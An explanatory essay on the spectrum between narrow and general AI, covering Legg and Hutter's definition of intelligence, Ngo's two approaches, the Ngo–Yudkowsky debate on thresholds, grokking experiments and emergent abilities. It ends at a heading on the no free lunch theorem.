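# The spectrum between narrow and general intelligence, and why AI may need both approaches

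## What are narrow and general intelligence, and what are the two approaches to building AI?

Narrow AI is software that does one task, or a small family of similar tasks, such as playing chess or filtering spam. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks, including tasks with few examples to learn from. Researchers have long treated the two as different kinds of machine. The underlying question is whether a system is good at a task because it was trained on exactly that task or because it reuses what it learned from others. The answer affects which jobs AI can take on soon and how well success at one task predicts success at another.

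### Legg's definition

The usual starting point is a definition by Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they identified the common features of psychologists' definitions and concluded that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that observes and acts, and its environment is whatever it acts on, together with a reward that tracks how well the agent is doing. In everyday terms, intelligence is the ability to do well on a broad range of cognitive tasks.

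This leaves open how the agent does well. In Legg and Hutter's own toy example, someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and the player guesses how many will land heads before they settle. A right guess wins both coins. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess one every time, which earns 50 cents a round on average. One player could be a single line of code that always outputs "one". Another could keep a count of past tosses and change its guess if the coins seemed biased. Once the second player has settled on guessing one, the two earn the same unless somebody swaps the coins. If each new coin lands heads nine times in ten, the first player would average 18 cents a round, while the second could learn to guess two and average 81.

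Legg and Hutter meant to leave this open, and their formal measure puts no limits on the agent's inner workings. It adds up the agent's performance over every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward is bounded, giving more weight to simpler ones. Nobody could prepare an agent for infinitely many environments one at a time, so Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, scores very low. It ranks below a crude learner that only keeps a table of which actions brought reward after which observations. But nobody can compute the measure exactly, and any real test is a finite list of tasks, which a determined developer can work through one by one.

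*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper with Legg as a co-author, also judges a system by what it accomplishes and not by how. It divides general intelligence into ten faculties, such as memory and reasoning. It also calls for private test questions, because a good score is weak evidence of general intelligence if the system has already seen the solutions. The system's history therefore still matters when choosing a test.

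### Ngo's two approaches

In his 2020 report *AGI Safety from First Principles*, Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, distinguished two ways for AI to become good at many tasks. In the task-based approach, developers optimise a system specifically for each task. In the generalisation-based approach, a system can do new tasks with little or no training on them, because it generalises from earlier experience.

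Ngo compared the task-based approach to electricity, which is powerful and has many uses, but someone has to design a device for each one, such as a lamp or a motor. Similarly, a computer can process any input, but a programmer has to write detailed instructions for each program. Ngo also classed the late-2010s agents that played the board game Go and the video games StarCraft and Dota as task-based. These agents learned by playing, without a programmer specifying their moves, but each was good only at the game in which it had an enormous amount of experience.

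Ngo's example of the generalisation-based approach was GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI trained to predict the next word in a large body of text and released in 2019. Without further training, it achieved the best results of its day on many other language tasks, whereas earlier language systems had scored well only after training on the particular task. GPT-3, its larger successor, was even more impressive. Ngo took these results as a sign that word prediction had produced an understanding of grammar and meaning that was useful well beyond prediction. The example is debatable because the web is full of translations, summaries and questions with answers, so a model that predicts web text gets some practice at those tasks too.

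Ngo's other example was humans. Evolution gave them fast learning and sensory, motor and social skills, and in childhood they add language and a detailed knowledge of society. Almost none of this is practice for the work adults are paid to do, but they can do that work because these skills are general. Ngo singled out abstraction, the ability to extract the structure that different situations share, so that people don't have to learn each situation separately. People can then communicate what they find, which lets societies make great progress within decades.

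Human practice is tiny by machine standards, even for a surgeon who trains for years. *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) reports that AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi, played over 5 million games against itself. A person who played ten games a day for sixty years would play about 220,000.

In Filan's 2022 interview *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, Ngo argued that narrow tasks allow a different method because a system can memorise many rules of thumb in a narrow domain. Memorising stops working when situations vary widely, when the task takes weeks or months, or when data is scarce. The system then has to "get more out of less". Ngo acknowledged that nobody yet understands in mechanistic detail what general intelligence is, and he called the concept a pointer more than a definition.

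The divide is much older than Ngo's terms for it. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) traces it to the founders of the field. In 1968, Marvin Minsky defined AI as making machines do tasks that would require intelligence in a human. John McCarthy's view, according to a later paraphrase, was that machines should do tasks they have never seen and that nobody has prepared them for. In 1958, Friedberg, an early machine learning researcher, wrote that for a machine to practise a profession or direct an organisation, people must either make the activity so exact a science that they can spell out every step, or build machines that manage without such instructions. Friedberg's second option turned out to include both of Ngo's approaches, because a program can play Go without such instructions and still be good only at Go.

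### How a model learns

Suppose a shop wants software that sorts its customers' emails into complaints and everything else.

In the old approach, staff first go through 10,000 past emails and label each one as a complaint or not. The model is a large mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes in an email and outputs the probability that it is a complaint, say 0.3. If the staff labeled that email a complaint, the training program adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have raised the probability. **Training** means making these adjustments for all the emails, usually many times over.

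**Testing** uses emails that the staff labelled but kept out of the training, perhaps another 1,000. The test score is the share that the model sorts correctly. If the test reused the training emails, a model that had only memorised them would get a perfect score. A test that many research teams share is called a benchmark. A good score shows modest generalisation, since the emails are new but the task and the shop are the same. It is little evidence of how well the model would sort letters to a hospital.

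*Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (Zhang, Qi and Zhou, 2024) says that until about 2016, people built most AI by labelling large amounts of data by hand and making a new model for each new task.

**Pre-training** removes the need for labels. A developer collects a vast amount of text and trains a model to predict the next word, and the actual next word in the text serves as the correct answer. After "I ordered these shoes three weeks ago and they still haven't", a good model gives a high probability to "arrived". Predicting well across billions of sentences requires a fair amount of information about grammar, shops and annoyed customers, which the model's weights come to hold. The shop can now paste in an email and ask whether it is a complaint, without its staff having labelled anything. A foundation model is a model that a developer trains once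 on broad data for many later uses.

The shop may have its own rule, for instance that a question about a late parcel counts as a complaint only after ten days. Staff label a few hundred emails by that rule and train the model further on them, which is called **fine-tuning**. A few hundred may be enough where the old way took 10,000, because the model has already learned English and only has to learn the rule.

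Then the shop wants the model to write the replies as well. Nobody can list the correct replies in advance, but the shop can score each reply afterwards, giving it 1 if the customer reports that the problem is solved and 0 if not. In **reinforcement learning**, the model produces many attempts, each is scored, and the training program adjusts the model's weights to make the kinds of reply that scored well more likely. This method suits Go very well because the result of the game is the score and a program can easily play itself millions of times, which makes Go a data-rich task. Handling one small shop's unhappy customers is a data-poor task, because the shop doesn't have millions of customers on whom to try out replies.

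Today's AI assistants have usually been through all of these stages, so a single system's abilities can come from both of Ngo's approaches. A high score on a task doesn't by itself show whether the skill came from broad pre-training or from later training on that task.

### Breadth, skill and the training needed

People who argue about whether a system is "general" often don't distinguish between how many tasks it can do, how well it does them, and how much training it needed for each one.

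*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) separates generality, or breadth, from performance, or depth, by putting them on the two axes of a grid. Performance starts at "emerging", about the level of an unskilled person, and rises through the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults to "superhuman". Zhang and colleagues reproduce the grid with its example systems. Calculator software is narrow and doesn't count as AI. The chess engine Stockfish is narrow and superhuman. ChatGPT is general but only "emerging", a 2023 rating that is well out of date for current language models.

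The grid does not measure how much training a system needed, although its "general" column does require the ability to learn new skills. In his paper, Chollet largely argues that this amount matters. He points out that with unlimited training data, developers can reach any level of skill at a task, which hides how well the system generalises. In his example, a person who plays chess well must have learned it using a general ability that could also be applied to other tasks, because nobody is born knowing the game. A program that reached the same skill another way need not have that general ability.

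The third quantity, the resources a system needs to adapt to a new task, also has to be counted in full. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI that acts in the physical world, includes every demonstration, piece of feedback and manual adjustment. It treats a large but fixed repertoire as weak evidence of adaptability, and fast learning within one narrow family of tasks as weak evidence of breadth. Some would go further and define intelligence by learning alone. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that such definitions have a natural measure, the speed of adaptation to new tasks, while definitions based on performance require an ever longer list of tests. This seems only half right, because someone still has to choose the new tasks.

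Four familiar cases come out differently on the three counts:

| | How many tasks | How well | Preparation for each task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pocket calculator | A few operations in arithmetic | Far better than people | Complete: engineers built in every operation |
| Chess engine | One game | Better than any person | Very heavy: hand-written rules, millions of practice games, or both |
| Language model | A very large number, mostly with text and code | Uneven, from expert to poor | Little or none for many tasks, heavy for some |
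| Adult person | A very large number, including physical ones | Passable at most, expert at a few | Little for everyday novelties, years for a profession |

The calculator has had no training, so the last column has to include design. It is purely a product of the task-based approach. Legg and Hutter suggest testing the chess engine by changing the rules of chess. Kasparov would still be a formidable opponent, but Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it.

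The language model and the person look alike in the first column, which is the easiest place to go wrong. A system can be broad because it generalises or because its developers trained it on many tasks. The second kind of breadth, coverage, can be just as useful on any task included in the training, and Chollet grants that skill at a task is the right thing to measure when people only want that task done as specified. The shop only needs its complaints sorted, so it has no reason to care how the model acquired the ability. The source of the ability matters to someone who wants to predict how the same model will do on work that nobody prepared it for.

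### Where the terms come from

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in a 1997 paper about weapons, *Nanotechnology and International Security*. Mark Gubrud, a researcher at the University of Maryland, used the term for systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and could stand in for people in nearly any industrial or military operation. The paper did little to spread the term. A few years later, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on ambitious AI under the working title "Real AI", and Goertzel asked friends for a less provocative title. According to Goertzel's *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Shane Legg suggested "Artificial General Intelligence" without knowing of Gubrud's earlier use. Goertzel dates the suggestion to about 2002, while Burnell and colleagues date it to 2001.

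At the time, the inventor Ray Kurzweil contrasted "narrow AI" with "strong AI". *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* quotes his 2005 description of narrow systems as ones that perform "particular functions" that once required human intelligence. Goertzel disliked the term "strong AI", partly because philosophers already used it for the idea that a suitable machine would really have a mind.

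People have never quite agreed on what AGI means. Gubrud judged a machine by whether it could replace people. The book that Goertzel and Pennachin edited added the ability to learn to solve problems unknown when the system was built. Ngo defines AGI as AI that generalises well enough to reach human level on a wide range of tasks, including those with little data. Legg himself now uses a scale. In The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, "minimal AGI" can handle the cognitive tasks that most people typically perform, and "full AGI" covers the whole range of human thought, up to creating new scientific theories.

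### Three claims

One of three claims Ngo drew from his distinction is that the two approaches are parts of a spectrum. The boundary between tasks is partly a matter of choice. For example, AlphaZero practised against itself and then faced human opponents, which could be counted as one task or two. If this is right, it is often more useful to ask how different a task is from anything in training than to ask whether a system is narrow or general.

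He also expected training on the task itself to go a long way wherever data is plentiful. Eric Drexler, a researcher who pictures advanced AI as a large collection of specialised services, expects this task-based approach to reach superhuman performance on a range of complex tasks, but Ngo was sceptical.

The remaining claim is that some work will need generalisation. Ngo's main example was running a company, which depends on so much context that nobody could gather or simulate enough examples to train on. He argued that AI which generalises would learn to do this well before directly trained AI, though he didn't say direct training could never succeed. The claim would be wrong if a system trained directly on the work of chief executives became good at the job before a generalising one did.

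## Is the difference between narrow and general intelligence one of degree?

Ngo thinks the difference is one of degree, which would let people watch AI become gradually more general and learn from each step. The rival view is that general intelligence depends on a particular mechanism, which a system either has or lacks. If so, experience with systems that lack the mechanism could be a poor guide to systems that have it.

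Ngo's case consists of three claims, each of which could be true without the others: the boundary between tasks is partly arbitrary, new tasks differ from familiar ones by varying amounts, and a system that memorises enough patterns has to begin understanding them.

### Where one task ends

Ngo gave the example of AlphaZero, which practised against itself and then played against people, who have different strategies and styles. This can be described either as AlphaZero doing the one task it had practised or as AlphaZero generalising from one task to another, though the program is the same in both cases.

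The number of tasks a system can do depends on how the tasks are divided. A program that sorts a shop's complaints does one task, or two if complaints about late parcels and broken shoes count separately. This makes it hard to define a general system as one that can do more than a certain number of tasks.

Narrow and general intelligence could differ in kind even if the boundary between them is vague. Imagine a program that looks up the sums of small numbers in a table and calculates the sums of large ones. People could disagree about whether to call it a lookup program or a calculating program, but looking up and calculating are still different procedures, and only calculating works for a sum that nobody put in the table. Similarly, narrow and general intelligence could rely on different mechanisms, even if many systems combine the two.

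The AlphaZero example is more useful for deciding what to measure. Similarity between tasks seems less arbitrary than the number of tasks. Playing Go against a person is very similar to playing it against a copy of oneself, and neither is much like running a company, however people count the tasks.

### How unfamiliar the new task is

Chollet sorts generalisation into levels by how much novelty a system can handle. At the bottom are programs that don't generalise at all because they face no uncertainty, such as a noughts-and-crosses program that searches every possible continuation. Local generalisation, or robustness, means handling new examples of a known task after training on many similar ones, such as telling cats from dogs in new photos. Broad generalisation, or flexibility, means handling a whole family of related tasks, including situations the developers could not foresee. A household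 robot would need it to make a cup of coffee in a stranger's kitchen. Extreme generalisation extends to entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with what the system has met before. In 2019, Chollet's only examples of it were humans and possibly some other animals.

Chollet also distinguishes tasks that are new only to the system from tasks that are new to its developer as well. A chess program may handle a position it has never encountered because its developer anticipated such positions and wrote a rule for them, so the success may owe more to the developer's foresight than to the program. The stricter test uses situations that neither the program nor its developer has encountered.

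Chollet calls this a spectrum and describes the history of AI as a slow climb up it, which fits Ngo's view. However, the levels are few and widely spaced, and nobody has a way to measure the distance between two arbitrary tasks.

If there were such a ruler, generality could be a single number. Suppose two systems sort emails into complaints and everything else. Half of the emails are complaints, so guessing scores 50%. Both systems score 95% at the shoe shop that supplied their training emails. Suppose also that every other workplace is some distance d from the shoe shop, based on how unfamiliar its emails are. With each step away, system A keeps half of its advantage over guessing, while system B keeps nine-tenths. A system's percentage score at distance d is then 50 + 45 × r^d, where r is the share of its advantage that it keeps with each step.

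| Whose emails | Distance | System A (r = 0.5) | System B (r = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same shoe shop | 0 | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Another shoe shop | 1 | 72.5% | 90.5% |
| A hotel | 2 | 61.3% | 86.5% |
| A bank | 3 | 55.6% | 82.8% |
| A hospital | 4 | 52.8% | 79.5% |

Testing the two systems at the original shop doesn't distinguish them, but at the hospital, system A does barely better than chance. Since r can be any number from 0 to 1, there is no obvious point at which a system stops being narrow.

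Real tasks are harder to rank by familiarity, but scores do tend to fall as tasks become less familiar. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train language models to write programs that simulate balls bouncing in a box. The models did well when the box was made smaller, so that the ball hit the walls more often. They also did fairly well when they had to combine skills from separate training problems, such as a rotating object and a rotating box. They did worst on cases that needed a new kind of solution, such as special starting positions that make the ball repeat the same path forever. These results fit a gradual decline, but they would also fit a sharp drop between recombining old methods and finding new ones.

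### Whether memorising leads to understanding

Ngo's argument about memorisation comes from a 2021 debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky regarded GPT-3 as a shallow memoriser of patterns. Ngo replied that there is "a continuous spectrum between pattern-memorisation and general intelligence". To store more patterns, a system has to describe them more abstractly and infer some parts from others. Someone who needs to remember one bus can just memorise its time, but someone who has to remember the whole timetable will soon notice that the buses leave every twenty minutes. When the patterns come from the real world, Ngo argued, this process gradually builds a model of the world.

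Ngo pointed to non-human animals, which range from simple to quite sophisticated without an obvious break. He also admitted that he had been closer to Yudkowsky's position before GPT-2 and GPT-3 appeared, so the theory deserved less credit for fitting them.

Later measurements support the idea that memory runs out. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on random strings, which contain no pattern to learn, and found that GPT-type models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter, or weight. When trained on real text, the models memorised specific passages until they reached that capacity. With still more text, they stored less about individual passages and more about patterns that recur across them.

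The same paper mentions a model with 8 billion parameters and about 7 terabytes of training text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the model can hold about 3.6 gigabytes, or about 1/2,000 of the text's size. Even if the text were losslessly compressed tenfold, it would be far too big to fit. A model that predicts such text well must therefore be using regularities in it.

Yudkowsky answered that how deep those regularities go is a separate question. He accepted that a system could get deeper by absorbing more patterns, but not that systems built like GPT-3 could continue until they matched the depth humans reach from far fewer patterns. Earlier network designs had improved for a while and then struggled with deeper patterns, and the current design might do the same.

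Thane Ruthenis, an AI safety researcher who defends the threshold view, made the doubt more concrete in 2023. If a language model is told that "vulpnftj" equals −1 and asked for 3 + vulpnftj, it answers 2, even though it has almost certainly never encountered that variable before. Ruthenis considers this a very limited kind of learning, because the model only puts a new name and value into a procedure for variables that it acquired in training. On this view, a model with enough such procedures would handle nearly any question people ask, even if it could not create new ones. Ruthenis conceded that, in the limit, a growing collection of procedures might amount to full general intelligence, but thought this could be a ruinously inefficient way to reach it.

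Given that concession, both sides agree that more patterns make a system more general, but they disagree about whether something else has to happen before it can invent its own methods.

### The case for a threshold

Ruthenis's main analogy is with Turing-completeness. A Turing-complete computer can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory. A simple pocket calculator can't, no matter how many buttons are added. It may lack only a small feature, such as a way to repeat a step until some condition holds, but without that feature there are programs it can never run.

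According to Ruthenis, human thought has crossed an equivalent threshold. People can treat a collection of parts as one new object and reason about how it behaves. For example, they can think of a series of chess moves as a strategy, or a mass of traders as a market. The new object has its own rules, just as stories have rules that nobody could learn from grammar. People can then build further abstractions from these objects, using pen and paper when their memory runs out, so in principle they can model anything. An agent in a world larger than its own mind would need this ability, because it can't know in advance what kinds of things it will have to understand.

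As evidence, Ruthenis observes that people can generally work out why an animal does what it does. Nobody has found octopuses succeeding through plans that humans cannot follow. If minds differed only in how much they had of many separate abilities, people should have found such cases.

The physicist David Deutsch reached a similar view of people, whom he calls "universal explainers", in his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*. In what he calls a jump to universality, small improvements suddenly give a system unlimited reach within some domain. For example, a script with one sign per word needs a new sign for every new word, while an alphabet can spell any new word with its existing letters, though the people who developed early alphabets may not have been aiming for that.

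Chimpanzee brains are very similar to human brains, and the two lineages separated just several million years ago, yet only humans have science and cities. Ngo took this to be Yudkowsky's main reason for expecting a sharp transition in how AI systems think. If a fairly small biological change made that much difference, a fairly small change to an AI system might too.

Ruthenis allows that a system could cross the threshold without an immediate change in what it can do. The crucial mechanism could start out weak and have little influence on behaviour, much as humans with modern-sized brains lived as hunter-gatherers for thousands of years. Smooth progress therefore would not easily refute the theory. The same allowance makes the theory hard to test, since a weak general intelligence would look much like a very capable system without the mechanism.

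### Replies to the threshold view

Turing-completeness is a very low bar. One Turing-complete system is just a row of black and white cells that change colour according to a simple rule about their neighbours. If generality has a similarly low threshold, AI may have crossed it decades ago, and every difference that matters in practice would be one of speed, memory and knowledge. A system can also cross a real line gradually. In the email example, if a workplace counts as within reach when the system scores at least 80% there, the system reaches distance 3 with r at 0.9, distance 7 at 0.95 and distance 40 at 0.99. The limit disappears only when r is exactly 1. That is a difference in kind, but a system approaching it would already have become far more useful.

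Ngo drew the opposite conclusion from the comparison with chimpanzees. He thought humans were unlikely to have evolved a major new thinking algorithm, because human and chimpanzee brains are so similar and had so little time to diverge. In his account, chimpanzees have a fair amount of general intelligence, but evolution did not direct it towards learning the skills needed to build an economy. Humans acquired a range of small adaptations that directed their intelligence towards those skills. They also acquired culture, which depends strongly on how accurately each generation copies the last. If too much gets lost, knowledge never accumulates, so a modest improvement in copying could start centuries of progress. AI systems train on the products of human culture from the beginning, so Ngo doubted that they had a similar leap ahead of them.

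This explains how a small change could have a huge effect, but it doesn't rule out a new algorithm. Yudkowsky said he had a more detailed explanation but declined to give it, because a correct public list of what current systems lack would help people build AGI. That may be a good reason to withhold it, but it leaves others with little to assess.

Impressive results in a single field don't settle the question either. In the debate, Yudkowsky was comfortable with the idea that AI would prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, before it became dangerously general. He considered designing molecular machines a different class of problem. Ngo also expected AI to become superhuman at proving theorems while still far from general, so success in mathematics fits both views.

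### Grokking

In one small case, researchers have watched memorisation give way to a general method. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on tables of modular arithmetic and similar operations. Modular addition works like adding hours on a 12-hour clock, where 9 plus 5 is 2. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so it had to learn the structure from the examples.

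In their best-known run, the task was division on a "clock" with 97 numbers, and the network trained on half of the division table. Within 1,000 training steps, it got nearly all the training examples right. On the other half, it hardly improved until about step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to reach near-perfect scores. Anyone who had stopped at step 50,000 would have concluded that the network could only memorise. The researchers called the late improvement grokking.

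Memorisation did not always lead to generalisation. For x³ + xy² + y on the same 97 numbers, the networks failed to generalise even when trained on 95% of the table, at least within the training time allowed. This counts against the simplest version of Ngo's argument, in which learning enough patterns always produces understanding.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how such a network works internally. They trained it to add on a clock with 113 numbers, using 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. The finished network places the numbers around a circle and adds them by rotation. To add a and b, it converts each number to an angle, so that a becomes 2πka/113, where the whole number k determines how the numbers are spaced around the circle. It then scores each possible answer c by cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which is largest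 when c is correct. It does this for five values of k and adds the results, which gives the correct answer a clearly higher total than the rest.

Once the researchers understood the method, they looked for it at earlier stages of training. They removed everything except the five rotations to test how well the rotations worked alone, and removed only the rotations to test how much the network depended on them. For about the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network memorised. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, the rotation method formed and the network relied on it increasingly, while scores on new sums barely changed. Between passes 9,400 and 14,000, the network lost the memorised answers and its scores on new sums rose sharply. The researchers attribute the change largely to weight decay, a training rule that keeps shrinking the network's weights. The rule favours rotation because it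 needs smaller weights than memorisation.

This is almost exactly the program that looks up some sums and calculates others. The two methods differ in kind, and *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) even describes the change as a move from rote memorisation to "principled understanding". One method replaced the other gradually over thousands of passes, but the test score rose suddenly because the new method didn't affect it until the old one was gone.

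Ruthenis also uses grokking as an analogy and treats the arrival of AGI as its most extreme case. The comparison is fair in one respect, because gradual progress inside a network is little help if nobody knows where to look. Nanda and colleagues had to work out how the finished network operated before they could trace its method back through training, and they could not predict when the jump would come.

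Prediction has since improved, at least for small networks. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) fits a formula for the start of generalisation to 384 different training set-ups. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, explain the delay by comparing how quickly networks memorise with how quickly they find the general rule. They measured how long networks of different sizes took to memorise random answers and to learn modular division. Small networks went straight to the general rule, even when they had room to memorise the whole training set. Larger networks memorise faster, and grokking began at roughly the size where memorising became quicker than finding the rule. Their fitted formulas implied that no size of network would grok consistently on clocks with more than about 168 numbers, and tests with 197 and 199 numbers were consistent with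 this.

A network can generalise before it fills its memory. On the same task, its ability to generalise can improve smoothly, or stay flat for a long time and then improve suddenly, depending on the size of the network and the amount of data.

Arithmetic tables are very different from ordinary language, and the effect seems milder on other data. *Omnigrok* (2022) reports weaker grokking with images, film reviews and molecules. Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, looked for it in small language models learning from web text. They tested the models on pairs of sentences, only one of which was grammatical, and checked whether the key phrase had appeared word for word in the training text. For five grammatical patterns, the models reached 80% accuracy on familiar phrases before unfamiliar ones. A sixth pattern showed no delay.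 The researchers had excluded patterns that the models learned too early or too late for a delay to be measurable, so the experiment shows that delays happen but not how common they are.

Reinforcement learning can produce a much sharper jump. Sun and colleagues gave a model with 4 billion parameters a set of puzzles in a programming language they had invented, based on an old computer game about sorting robots. At first it solved none of them, even with 128 attempts at each. The researchers started by rewarding partly correct programs, then switched to rewarding only perfect ones. For about 450 more training steps, fewer than 1% of the model's programs were perfect. Then it found the key strategy and was soon solving nearly all of the puzzles.

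### Whether sudden abilities are real

Similar jumps appear when researchers compare models of different sizes. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities", which small models lack and larger ones have. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that scores on some tasks were no better than guessing until models reached a certain scale, and then became much better. If these jumps were real, they would count against the view that generality increases smoothly.

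In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many apparent jumps in AI models' abilities come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer has ten digits and counts only if every digit is right. A model that gets each digit right half of the time, independently of the others, gets the full answer right about once in a thousand tries. Its success rate rises to 11% at 80% accuracy per digit, 35% at 90%, and 90% at 99%. Steady improvement on individual digits can therefore look like a long period of failure followed by a sudden gain in ability.

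Pass/fail scoring can make gradual improvement look even more sudden. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a hidden score z = a log s + b, where s is the size of the model and a and b are constants. If the benchmark records 1 when z is above some threshold and 0 otherwise, its result jumps from 0 to 1 at a single size, although z changes smoothly. The 2026 jump in scores on ARC-AGI-3, a test made of unfamiliar games, raises the same question of whether the underlying ability also jumped.

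A jump that comes from the scoring can still matter to users. A phone number with one wrong digit is useless. In the debate between Ngo and Yudkowsky, the researcher Carl Shulman pointed out that lower error rates per step could bring disproportionate gains in programming, engineering and management, which require long chains of correct steps.

Some jumps remain under finer measures. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) cites Du and colleagues' finding that some abilities appear only once a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, falls below a certain level. Continuous scoring did not remove this tipping point. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports sudden shifts in several continuous measures at once, including word length and vocabulary. In November 2026, the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* concluded that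 the choice of measure explains some reported jumps but not all.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) may offer the best way to reconcile sudden leaps in ability with steady improvement. Most comparisons use one training run at each model size. Zhao and colleagues trained hundreds of small models, with those of the same size differing only in their random starting points. The models were trained to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, some models had learned a method that worked for longer numbers, others had not, and few were in between, even under a continuous measure of error. As model size increased, the share of models that succeeded rose fairly smoothly. A researcher who trained only one model per size could therefore see either a leap or a steady climb, depending on luck.

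Models with a single layer never learned to add longer numbers, however wide the researchers made them, so there was also one real threshold. But it was well below the size at which most runs succeeded. The researchers found similar groups in language models that answered multiple-choice questions, although the split there was mainly between models that had learned the answer format and those that hadn't.

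A smooth loss curve can also hide sudden jumps. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) split a model's overall loss into the losses on groups of similar examples. They found frequent breakthroughs on particular groups that did not show in the overall loss.

### Which kinds of continuum survive

In performance, the difference between narrow and general intelligence is well described as one of degree. Systems differ in how far they can move from familiar tasks and how quickly their performance drops as they do, and nobody has shown that these differences fall into two natural groups. But the mechanisms behind that performance can differ in kind. A network that memorizes sums works differently from one that computes them as rotations around a circle, even if training can gradually turn one into the other.

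Ngo's spectrum doesn't require progress to be smooth over time. A system can move far along it quickly when a new method takes over, a training run happens to succeed, or errors become rare enough for the system's work to be usable. Fewer errors could have sudden economic effects even if the system itself improved gradually.

The claim that general intelligence as a whole has a single threshold is the hardest to settle. The measured jumps are in particular skills, such as adding long numbers or following an answer format. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) similarly distinguishes emergent capabilities from emergent intelligence. Hundreds of small jumps at different times would add up to fairly smooth progress, which is what Kangaslahti and colleagues saw in the overall loss. For Ruthenis to be right, one skill would have to enable most of the others, and the obvious candidate is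 the ability to invent new abstractions and build on them. The grokking experiments show that a network can learn one new method and use it throughout one table of sums, but they do not test whether a network could learn a way of finding methods for everything else.

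## Is any intelligence fully general?

A system at the far end of the spectrum would do well at every task, however unfamiliar. In the email example, its r would be exactly 1, so it would sort a hospital's emails as well as the shoe shop's. Legg and Hutter's formal measure is the best-known attempt to describe such an ideal. A theorem from the 1990s rules out the most ambitious version of this ideal. Some researchers, including Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, think AI developers should stop aiming for generality.

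### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter give every agent a score, which they call its universal intelligence:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in the set E

The agent is π, and μ is one environment, such as chess or the coin-guessing game. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to earn there. E contains every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1, so V lies between 0 and 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it, while most random strings have no description much shorter than themselves. Σ adds up the results for all the environments, and the total, Υ, is the agent's score.

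The term 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of each environment. Every extra bit of complexity halves it, so an environment of 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024 and one of 20 bits has a weight of about a millionth. Suppose, with unrealistically small numbers, that the coin game takes 10 bits to describe and chess takes 20. A perfect chess player that earns nothing at the coin game gets 2^(−20) in total. A crude learner that earns half the reward at the coin game and nothing at chess gets 0.5 × 2^(−10), or 512 times as much, which is why Deep Blue does so badly.

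Some environments have to count more than others, because nobody can spread equal weight over infinitely many of them. Legg and Hutter favour simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth. Intelligence tests count 10 as the correct answer, so they reward people for using Occam's razor.

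AIXI, a theoretical agent, has the highest possible score. It considers every environment it might be in, weighs each by its simplicity, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. Nobody can build AIXI, because no program can compute K for every environment. Even an ideal learner would fail in some environments. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, someone lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each. Answering yes wins the note, except that the questioner shoots anyone who says yes to the thirteenth. A good learner will have noticed by then that yes wins money and will probably say it again, while a player who missed the pattern might say no and survive.

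Another difficulty is that a program's length depends on the programming language. Legg and Hutter reply that changing the language adds at most a fixed number of bits, which is small for any reasonable choice. But a difference of 100 bits changes a weight by a factor of 2^100. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), which Hutter co-wrote, proves that a different choice of language can put AIXI close to the lowest possible score. With the right language, any fixed set of rules that a computer can follow can get close to the highest. For example, someone could design a language in which the shortest program describes a world that rewards only the answer "one". A single line of code that always outputs "one" would then score very high.

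*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts Legg and Hutter's informal definition but rejects their use of Occam's razor to justify the formula. This distinction seems fair. The phrase "a wide range of environments" is sensible, but turning it into a number requires deciding which environments matter most, and mathematics alone doesn't determine that.

### The no free lunch theorem

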